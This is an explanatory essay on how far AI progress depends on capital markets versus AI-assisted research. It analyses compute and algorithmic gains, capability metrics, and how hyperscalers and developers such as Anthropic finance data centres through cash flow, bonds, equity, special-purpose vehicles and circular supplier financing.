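# Capital markets and the pace of AI progress

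## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have improved quickly since the early 2020s. One common explanation is that investors and large technology companies pay for more computing power every year, and models trained with more computing power perform better. The other is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computing power, and AI systems now do a growing part of this research.

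Few people deny that money and AI's help with its own development both affect the pace of progress, but they disagree about how much each contributes. A fall in share prices or less willingness to lend could slow AI considerably if progress depends mainly on money, but would matter less if AI systems already drive much of their own improvement. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay from 2025, argued that progress tracked added computing power too closely for a self-reinforcing loop to be believable. In contrast, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, estimated that recent progress at that leading developer was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI help.

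### How developers build a model, and what it costs

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. Developers first gather and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer, or correct answers to mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. Using the finished model, which is called inference, also takes computing power, especially with reasoning models, which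 developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

"Compute" means computing power. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Research compute is used for experiments that test new methods, and most of the rest is used to serve customers. A single leading training run costs roughly $500 million in compute, but Bengio and colleagues attribute most of AI companies' compute spending to research and development, so the cost of the final run is a poor guide to the total cost of a model.

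Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, that run the largest cloud data centres. Some AI developers own their computers and others rent them. When a developer rents, the spending on its extra compute appears in another company's capex.

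Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. According to Bengio and colleagues, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved between twofold and sixfold a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates the yearly efficiency gain at about sixfold.

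Since the two factors multiply, their shares of growth are calculated with logarithms. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold, and added compute accounts for log 5 / log 15, or 59%, of that growth. With a twofold efficiency gain the share is 70%, and with a sixfold gain it is 47%. Whether compute accounts for most of the growth therefore depends on which published estimate of efficiency is used. Efficiency gains also depend on money, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips.

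Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. It is only one source of algorithmic progress, since human researchers were making models more efficient long before AI could assist them much. AI uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply the work researchers get done. A tenfold uplift does not make AI improve ten times as fast. As Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, AI assistance speeds up only the research work and does not by itself give a developer more chips or data.

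### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one number. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the hard ones. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. A ten-point gap should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, so a change in the slope of scores over time indicates faster or slower progress. From September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, to mid-2026, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

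METR's time horizon expresses capability in human working time. The procedure, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with skilled people, who do a set of software tasks against the clock. AI agents (models equipped with tools for acting on a computer) then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

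Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work unsupervised. The skilled person used for comparison is closer to a new hire than to an employee who knows the project.

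*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Drawing on METR's latest update, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models' horizon had reached roughly a human working week and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. When Epoch AI launched its index, five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, so the two measures agree fairly well.

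Neither measure is perfect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can therefore hide a change in the real rate of improvement. METR's older set of tasks was unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Money can also distort benchmark scores. Interconnects describes laboratories paying up to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to popular tests, which may raise scores without improving wider ability much.

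### Three claims about money

The idea that a financial boom is behind AI progress bundles together three separate claims:

- Spending drives capability.
- Outside finance, meaning money raised from lenders or new shareholders, makes that spending possible, because companies' own operating cash flow would not cover it.
- Enthusiasm beyond what expected returns justify, including the fear of missing out, sets the size of the spending.

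Someone can accept that spending drives capability and reject the rest. Capability might depend heavily on data centres that a hyperscaler, after a sober calculation, pays for entirely out of its existing profits. But if spending did little for capability, who paid and why would hardly matter to the pace of AI.

The link between spending and capability would be supported if similar methods produced better models when developers gave them more compute, and if gains slowed wherever the growth of compute slowed. A correlation over time is weak evidence, since compute, data and research effort have all grown together. The link would be doubtful if the best models kept improving at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips. A cheap model that comes close to the best ones is weaker evidence against the link than it seems, because its makers may have used distillation, which trains a small model on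 the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because somebody has to pay for the stronger model first.

Company accounts are the most direct evidence on outside finance. The claim gains support if a company's capital spending exceeds the cash its business generates, or if developers could not pay their compute bills without new investors. Borrowing alone is weak evidence, since a rich company may borrow simply because debt is cheap. Rapid sales growth would weaken the claim over time, because more revenue pays for more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. But a developer whose sales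 grow eightfold can still need outside money if its compute bill grows as fast.

Excess enthusiasm is the hardest of the three to establish, because the test compares actual spending with the returns a well-informed investor ought to expect, which nobody can observe. Bengio and colleagues describe investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as a bet on uncertain returns. A large bet on a modest chance of enormous profits can be reasonable and still lose, so neither later losses nor later profits would show whether investors had been carried away. How companies set their budgets is better evidence. Raising them whenever rivals did, with no change in their own orders or forecasts, would support the claim, while basing them on signed contracts and the use of existing data centres would count against it. Even then, spending driven by rivalry is not necessarily excessive. Interconnects described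 steep industrial competition as the likely main driver of progress in 2025, and a company that spends heavily because a competitor would otherwise take its market may have calculated correctly.

### Growth and acceleration

Growth is the rate at which capability rises, and acceleration is an increase in that rate. The two can have different causes. For example, a capability index might rise 10 points a year for three years and 20 points in the fourth. If compute grew at the same pace throughout and AI help with research began to matter only in the fourth year, that help would explain the acceleration but not the earlier growth.

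| Source of the gain (invented figures) | Each of years 1–3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Methods found without AI help | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Methods found because of AI help | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All sources | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Added compute accounts for 56% of the whole rise but none of the doubling. In this case, an investor who says money built modern AI and a researcher who says AI caused the recent speed-up would both be right.

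Acceleration alone does not prove self-improvement. A one-off change of method or a burst of extra compute can also speed up progress, without any loop in which AI builds better AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the history of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fitting. Three measures had accelerated, and the best description was a break between ordinary models and reasoning models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The paper dates the break to 2024 and links it to a change in technique, with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more compute at the time of use. The three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth showed no acceleration.

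Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has written this distinction into its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Overall progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating that research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, because a pace of 14 ECI points a year is more than double the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models but only matches the trend since September 2024.

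### Taking one cause away

A counterfactual question makes the dispute more precise: how much slower would capability grow without the funding, or without AI's help in research? "Without the funding" can describe three different worlds, and existing data centres remain in all three. For the link between spending and capability, the comparison is a world in which the stock of compute stops growing. For outside finance, it is a world in which companies buy only what their own cash flow covers. For enthusiasm, it is a world in which they buy what a sober estimate of returns would support. Companies still buy many new chips in the last two worlds, so an estimate for the first sets an upper limit on the effect of a market crash, provided the crash does not also shut down computers already running or disperse the people who use them.

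Published estimates of this sort are rough. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the share of compute that developers devote to improving capabilities at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by about a year. Developers in this scenario keep their chips but put them to other uses, so the estimate concerns research compute and offers little direct evidence about finance. For the other cause, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI help has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If that figure is right, removing the help would cut the present pace by about two-fifths.

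Two such results need not add up to 100%, because research requires both labour and compute. Cotra uses a simple textbook formula in which the two inputs matter equally and the pace of discovery is the square root of their product. Suppose AI help multiplies research labour by four, and new funding multiplies research compute by four. The pace rises from 1 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a gain of 3. Without the AI help, the pace would be √(1 × 4) = 2, which loses two-thirds of the gain. Without the extra compute, it would also be 2. Each cause is therefore "responsible" for 67% of the gain, and the total is 133%.

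The excess over 100% comes from the part of the gain that exists only when both causes are present. If labour were useless without matching compute, removing either cause would eliminate the entire gain, and the shares would sum to 200%. If AI researchers could largely make up for missing chips, say by designing experiments that need less compute, removing either cause would do little harm, and the shares would sum to less than 100%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on an empirical question, which is how far research labour can substitute for compute.

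The two causes are also hard to remove separately in practice. AI systems that do research run on chips that cost money, so a cut in funding also reduces the amount of AI help. Better models bring in revenue and attract investors, so without AI's help in research, there would probably be less money for data centres after a year or two.

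## Who pays for AI data centres

The five largest hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent $159 billion on capex in 2022 and will probably spend about five times as much in 2026. The yearly totals below come from *By the Numbers*, a summary in the magazine *Chief Investment Officer* of figures that the fund manager Vanguard calculated from Bloomberg data. The forecasts are averages of analysts' estimates from July 2026.

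| Year | Capex ($bn) | Bonds sold ($bn) | Bonds as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | 47.9 | 30% |
| 2023 | 154 | 17.2 | 11% |
| 2024 | 241 | 20.1 | 8% |
| 2025 | 416 | 93.3 | 22% |
| 2026 | 777 (forecast) | 132 (to July) | |
| 2027 | 1,080 (forecast) | | |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts third-quarter spending by the four biggest spenders at $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The total excludes Oracle. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Microsoft spent the other $45.2 billion, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), a Russian report on the companies' fundraising. Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's total, and much of the rest went on things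 like warehouses.

In January the four companies planned to spend a little over $640 billion in 2026. By October the total was $720–740 billion. This was slightly less than in July because Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion after suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald counts Microsoft's plan of $170 billion towards 2026 while ServerNews dates it to 2027, probably because Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June. Oracle, which is not one of the four, expects to spend $90–95 billion this year. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a trillion dollars that year. Analysts expect spending by the four and Oracle to level off at $1.15–1.19 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030.

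### How far the companies' own cash goes

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its customers after paying its running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capex, and when it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. When a company builds data centres with operating cash flow, its existing shareholders are paying, because they could have received that money as dividends. They get a larger business in return, and they bear the loss if the data centres earn too little.

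In 2023 the five companies' operating cash flow of roughly $360 billion more than covered their capex of $154 billion, according to their annual reports. The margin has since shrunk quickly. The four companies in Fitzgerald's figures had $209 billion of free cash flow in the year to September 2025 and $62 billion in the year to September 2026. His growth rates imply that they spent about $640 billion on capex in the latter year. Adding the $62 billion of free cash flow gives operating cash flow of about $702 billion.

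In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at around minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages bond portfolios at the investment company Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt. If capital expenditure that year matches analysts' forecast of $1,080 billion, his figure implies operating cash flow of about $880 billion in 2027.

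| Period | Companies | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capex ($bn) | Share of capex that cash flow could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Five | about 360 | 154 | about 235% |
| Year to September 2026 | Four, without Oracle | about 700 | about 640 | about 110% |
| Calendar 2026 | Four, without Oracle | 700–750 (assumed) | 720–740 | 95–104% |
| 2027 | Five | about 880 (implied) | 1,080 (forecast) | about 81% |

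These are rough estimates, and the ones for 2026 are probably a little high, because Fitzgerald's capex totals include some leased equipment that companies leave out when they calculate free cash flow. There are also large differences between companies within the group. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, so its operations generated about $42 billion in cash, or 82% of its capex. Companies also need cash for other purposes, including dividends, acquisitions and repaying old debt.

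Hyperscalers did not need outside finance for their capital spending in 2023, but they are starting to need it in 2026. Forecasts put their 2027 capital spending at about $1,080 billion, 39% more than in 2026. If they could spend only their forecast operating cash flow, the total would be about $880 billion, 13% more than in 2026. Outside money would therefore pay for less than a fifth of the spending in 2027 but about two-thirds of its growth.

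That calculation probably understates the role of outside money. Hyperscalers earn part of their operating cash flow by renting computers to AI developers, who pay partly with money from investors. If those investors withdrew, the hyperscalers' cash flow would fall. Hyperscalers also use many data centres that other companies build and finance, and the cost of building these doesn't appear in the hyperscalers' capex.

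Forecasts for the whole industry put the share of outside finance higher. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with $1.5 trillion coming from external capital (cited in the Bank of England's *All chips in!*). Of that $1.5 trillion, $800 billion would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) likewise expected external finance, mostly debt, to cover about half of some $5 trillion in spending over five years. These forecasts include companies with much weaker cash flow than Alphabet or Microsoft. They also concern how companies will pay, whereas the table shows how much they could pay out of their own cash.

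### Bonds and credit lines

A company that sells a bond receives money now and promises fixed interest payments and repayment on a set date. The buyers are mostly insurers, pension funds and bond funds. They get no share of the profits if AI succeeds. If AI disappoints, the company's shareholders take the loss first, and bondholders lose interest or principal only if the company can't pay. Bondholders who sell before the repayment date can also lose money, because the price of an existing bond falls when investors demand higher yields.

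Meta issued its first bond in August 2022. By mid-November 2026 it owed bondholders roughly $109 billion, according to *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026). That month it sold €9 billion of bonds in six parts. The shortest pays 4.3% a year and repays investors in 2031. The longest pays 6.4% a year until 2065, so Meta owes €64 a year for 39 years on each €1,000 invested, whatever happens to AI. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, so bonds this long will outlast several generations of the chips they help pay for. The borrower will have to pay for replacement chips while it is still paying for the first ones.

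Amazon and Alphabet have borrowed the most. By Brill's count, Amazon issued about $99 billion of debt in 2026 and Alphabet about $80 billion, including large amounts in foreign currencies. Meta and Oracle issued $25 billion each. Brill writes that Microsoft had issued none, but ServerNews reported a $25 billion Microsoft bond sale at the start of November. His total for Meta also looks too low if it is meant to include November, when Meta sold $15 billion of dollar notes on top of the euro bonds.

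With bank credit, the borrower usually arranges a limit in advance and takes the money only when it needs it. The lender earns fees and interest, and bears the loss if the borrower defaults. At the end of September Amazon had $20 billion of unsecured credit lines. It has since disclosed an arrangement of up to about $80 billion to finance equipment deliveries, available from early 2027 until the third quarter of 2028. The sum will depend on how much equipment Amazon orders, when, and at what price.

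Banks also lend to data-centre developers, electricity companies and private credit funds. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve put the largest American banks' combined exposure to these borrowers and to the technology companies at close to $1 trillion. Exposure is the amount at stake, and the banks would lose only part of it in a downturn.

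### New shares, private rounds and stock-market listings

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money. The buyers get part of the business and a claim on its future profits, and they bear losses first. Existing shareholders also pay indirectly, because each of their shares now represents a smaller fraction of the company.

Until recently the big technology companies used spare cash to buy back their own shares, but some are now selling new ones. Rijo reports that Alphabet has stopped its buybacks and raised $84.75 billion of new equity. Meta has sold $37.5 billion of new shares and prepared to sell up to $60 billion more. Oracle completed a $20 billion share sale and then announced another $20 billion of fundraising, half in shares and half in notes whose interest rate moves with the market.

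Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on outside money than hyperscalers do. A hyperscaler can pay for AI with profits from advertising, retail or office software, but these developers have no older business to draw on. While they remain private, they raise money in funding rounds, in which venture funds, large investors and often their own suppliers buy shares at a negotiated price. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, so the investors got nearly 7% of the company (Anthropic, 2026).

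In November Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, selling shares at $83 each. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). It was the largest listing in history. The previous record-holder was SpaceX, the rocket company that also has an AI division, which had raised $85.7 billion in total after its June listing. Early investors and employees can also sell their shares in a listing and keep the proceeds, but $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that buyers paid went to Anthropic, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

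In about six months, Anthropic raised $182.6 billion (65 + 91.6 + 26) by selling shares, more than the five hyperscalers' total capex in 2023. A developer that could pay for its computing power from revenue would have little reason to sell so much equity, though the fundraising does not prove that Anthropic would otherwise have run out of money. The supply of such funding can also change quickly. ServerNews reports that OpenAI had earlier reduced the amount it was raising.

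### A data centre in a company of its own

Hyperscalers can also get data centres built without borrowing the money themselves. They usually do this through a special-purpose vehicle, a company whose only business is to own a particular project. The hyperscaler first signs a long lease or promises to buy a fixed amount of computing power. The vehicle borrows against the future income from this contract and builds the data centre. Once the building is ready, the vehicle uses the hyperscaler's payments to repay the lenders. Since the vehicle is the borrower, its loans don't normally count as the hyperscaler's debt.

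Meta has two projects of this sort, in Louisiana and Texas, together expected to cost $41 billion. According to Fitzgerald, Meta owns 20% of them and has committed to provide 20% of the money, or $8.2 billion. Outside investors must supply the remaining $32.8 billion. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. Because neither lease has started, the future rent counts as a commitment and does not yet appear as debt on Meta's balance sheet.

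The contracts determine who would lose money if Meta no longer wanted the buildings. Suppose, with invented figures, that lenders provided $30 billion of the $41 billion and the owners, including Meta, provided $11 billion. If the contracts let Meta leave and the sites then sold for $25 billion, the owners would lose their whole $11 billion and the lenders would lose $5 billion. But a technology company may give a residual value guarantee, a promise that the property will be worth at least a stated amount when the lease ends. If Meta had guaranteed $30 billion in this example, it would have to pay the lenders' $5 billion shortfall, so Meta would bear that risk even though the debt belonged to the vehicle.

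The Federal Reserve found that by mid-2026 seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had also made more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay commitments (contracts under which a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered). High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of the debt backed by such commitments. Many people who have never bought a technology share may therefore be exposed to this debt through a pension or an insurance policy.

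### When the supplier lends the money

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, lent Anthropic $42 billion for infrastructure, including Broadcom's own chips, as ServerNews reported in early November 2026.

Suppose $10 billion of such a loan comes back to Broadcom as payment for chips. Broadcom has as much cash as before, it has handed over the chips, and Anthropic owes it $10 billion plus interest. Broadcom can report $10 billion of sales, but if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will have given the chips away, except for whatever it can recover. Anthropic gets computers it would otherwise have needed another lender or new shareholders to pay for. Anthropic's listing, two weeks after the ServerNews report, raised far more than the loan, which makes an early default less likely.

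Guarantees can create similarly circular financing without a loan from the supplier. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarises the Federal Reserve's account. An AI company borrows from a third party to buy chips and offers the chips as security. The chip maker guarantees the lender that the chips will keep a certain resale value. Often the chip maker or a hyperscaler also buys shares in the borrower. If demand for AI fell, the chip maker would sell fewer new chips while having to compensate lenders for the low price of used ones.

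A chip trains a model equally well whether the supplier or the customer paid for it, but supplier financing makes orders weaker evidence of demand. Rising orders normally suggest that customers expect to earn enough from the chips to justify the price, but a customer spending the seller's money has less reason to be careful. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) accordingly warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. This difficulty also affects any forecast of AI progress that treats orders as a sign that the boom can pay for itself.

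### Why the totals for AI debt differ

Published totals for AI debt in 2026 run from little more than $100 billion to over $4 trillion. Much of the difference arises because some totals count issuance, which is what companies borrow during a period, while others count outstanding debt, which is everything they owe on a given date. The largest totals also include commitments that are not debts. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) compares several of the definitions. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's figures, and Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the companies and obligations behind the largest of them.

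| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $132bn | Bonds sold by five hyperscalers, January to July 2026 | Chief Investment Officer |
| $228–296bn | Bonds sold by the same five, estimates for 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Over $305bn | AI-related bonds sold by hyperscalers, forecast for all of 2026 | Morningstar |
| About $368bn | AI-related bonds from all borrowers with good credit ratings | EconoTimes |
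| $599bn | AI-related debt issued in 2026, a market estimate | EconoTimes |
| Over $680bn | Debt for advanced computing issued by October, including some private sales to large investors | Lichtenberg |
| Over $800bn | Everything seven large technology firms will owe at the end of 2026, on their balance sheets | Lichtenberg |
| Over $1.1tn | Outstanding public debt for advanced computing, from all borrowers | Lichtenberg |
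| Over $3tn | The same seven firms' future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees | Lichtenberg |
| Over $4tn | Debt plus such commitments at six hyperscalers, including SpaceX | Faisal |

The Federal Reserve's totals for the seven firms add up to about $3.8 trillion, which is close to the Bank of England's $4 trillion, although the Federal Reserve includes the chip companies Broadcom and Nvidia and the Bank of England includes SpaceX instead.

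Neither sum is a forecast of losses. The Federal Reserve counts commitments at their full future value, but a payment of $10 billion due in ten years is worth about $6.1 billion today at 5% interest. It also counts guarantees at the most they could cost, though many will probably cost nothing. But the $680 billion leaves out some kinds of private loan, so actual borrowing was higher.

Published percentages also differ in what they measure. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings in 2026, while Vanguard put their share of the US market at 11% up to July. The Federal Reserve's figure is about 31% because it counts all borrowing for advanced computing by companies with good credit ratings and leaves banks and other financial firms out of the comparison.

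### Can the borrowers afford it?

Brill offers a reassuring comparison of the hyperscalers' debt and earnings. Since the end of 2024, their debt has risen by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by $323 billion, so the extra debt is about 1.1 times the extra yearly earnings. A household that takes on $36,500 of new debt while its annual income rises by $32,300 has not obviously borrowed too much.

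EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the cost of assets wearing out, which is unusually large for AI data centres. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years. If the same share applies to all its capex that quarter, Alphabet spent about $33 billion on this equipment, which adds about $5.6 billion a year to its costs for the next six years. Each further quarter of purchases adds a similar amount or more. None of this reduces EBITDA, although Alphabet must replace the machines to keep the same capacity.

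The comparison also omits leases that haven't started and guarantees to other companies. Growth in EBITDA suggests that hyperscalers can comfortably pay interest on their current debt, but the forecast of minus $200 billion in free cash flow suggests that they couldn't pay for another year of rising capex without borrowing.

### Signs of strain in the credit markets

When a company has to sell a lot of debt, it may need to offer a concession, a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds pay. Brill expects prices to become more attractive for lenders as borrowers compete for capital, which would mean larger concessions. Invesco is keeping cash to buy later. At the start of November, Meta's dollar notes paid as much as 7.5%, while Microsoft's paid between 4.85% and 6.35%. Some of this gap may reflect different repayment dates.

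Most of the rise in borrowing costs comes from higher government bond yields rather than doubts about hyperscalers. Those yields were near two-decade highs in several countries in November, which raised borrowing costs for all companies. A bond's spread, the extra yield it pays compared with a government bond, is a better guide to how investors view the borrower. For companies with good ratings, the average spread was still below 0.8 percentage points, and the heavy supply of new AI debt had not raised it much. Investors also placed €53 billion of orders for Meta's €9 billion of euro bonds.

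The strain was clearer among weaker borrowers. Oracle spends heavily relative to its size, and its spreads widened as investors questioned how it would pay for its plans. CoreWeave, which rents AI computing power to other companies, had issued bonds at 9.67%, and by November their yield had risen to 15%. If these bonds had five years left to run, that rise would cut their price to about 82% of face value. A company in this position can keep using the chips it has already bought but would find it very expensive to borrow to buy more. Brill writes that lenders also increasingly want faster repayment, stronger leases and completed data centres instead of construction sites.

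Shareholders were nervous too. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in off-exchange trading after it reported negative free cash flow. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices partly recovered. When the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 people at banks, funds and other financial firms in September and October, 87% named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring.

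In late November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that trouble could spread. If investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue, they might doubt a hyperscaler's ability to honour its leases and guarantees, and the vehicles and developers that had borrowed against those commitments would struggle to refinance their loans. Banks and funds might sell other assets to cover their losses. Because outsiders cannot see exactly who has promised what to whom, lenders might also reduce credit to sound borrowers. The Bank found that AI investment was supporting global growth, that recent market falls had spread little, and that the UK financial system had coped well. It expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027.

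A loss of confidence would not stop the spending at once, partly because companies have already committed to much of it. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026.

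## From spending to working computers

Money affects AI capability only once companies have turned it into running computers. How much computing power a dollar buys, and how soon, depends on chip prices, construction times and shortages.

### What one dollar buys

Builders describe the size of a data centre by the electrical power its computers can draw. One gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, of which computer hardware accounts for $30 billion, or 68%. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, is $38 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives a finer breakdown by the research firm Bernstein. Together, these sources suggest that a dollar divides roughly as follows:

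| Item | Cents |
|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | 57 |
| Networking: switches, network cards and cables | 10 |
| Storage | 1 |
| Generators and turbines | 6 |
| Transformers | 5 |
| Backup power supplies | 4 |
| Cooling | 4 |
| Land, buildings, labour and other equipment | 13 |

Once the site is open, it costs only about $0.9 billion a year to run, including electricity. Almost all the money has to be raised before the site has any customers, so the project depends heavily on lenders and shareholders who are willing to wait for a return.

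### From order to operation

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The chips go in last, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that they start operating between six weeks and six months after sale.

Even this shorter delay matters when sales are growing fast. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s. (The H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, serves as a standard unit.) Epoch AI calculated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two.

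These delays make it easier for a company to slow the growth of its compute than to speed it up. A company that raises more money today may need two years to get a finished, powered building. If money runs short, it can cut its chip orders, the largest item in its budget, and its compute will stop growing within months. Long-term purchase commitments like Alphabet's limit how much it can cut.

### More spending and better chips

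The compute a company buys equals the money it spends multiplied by the compute it gets per dollar. The yearly growth factors therefore multiply too:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these figures imply that spending has grown by about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68). On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 56% of the growth in computing power and better performance per dollar for 44%.

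The periods don't match exactly, and the estimate of value is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year, which implies spending growth of between 51% and 84%. Hyperscalers' capex has been growing by about 70% a year, which is within that range.

The averages also hide a large change from one year to the next. Adding up the group's quarterly estimates of chip spending, in 2025 dollars, gives these totals:

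| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in compute per dollar | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39bn | | | |
| 2024 | $120bn | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196bn | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Extra spending accounted for 85% of the growth in 2024 but only 43% in 2025, when buyers switched to Nvidia's much more powerful Blackwell chips. A forecast based only on capex would have missed more than half of the growth in 2025. However, the spending boom also helps produce better chips, because chip designers pay for research out of what their customers spend.

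These figures rely on manufacturers' published performance, which can differ a lot from performance on real workloads. Running AI agents, for example, depends heavily on memory as well as raw calculation. One of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

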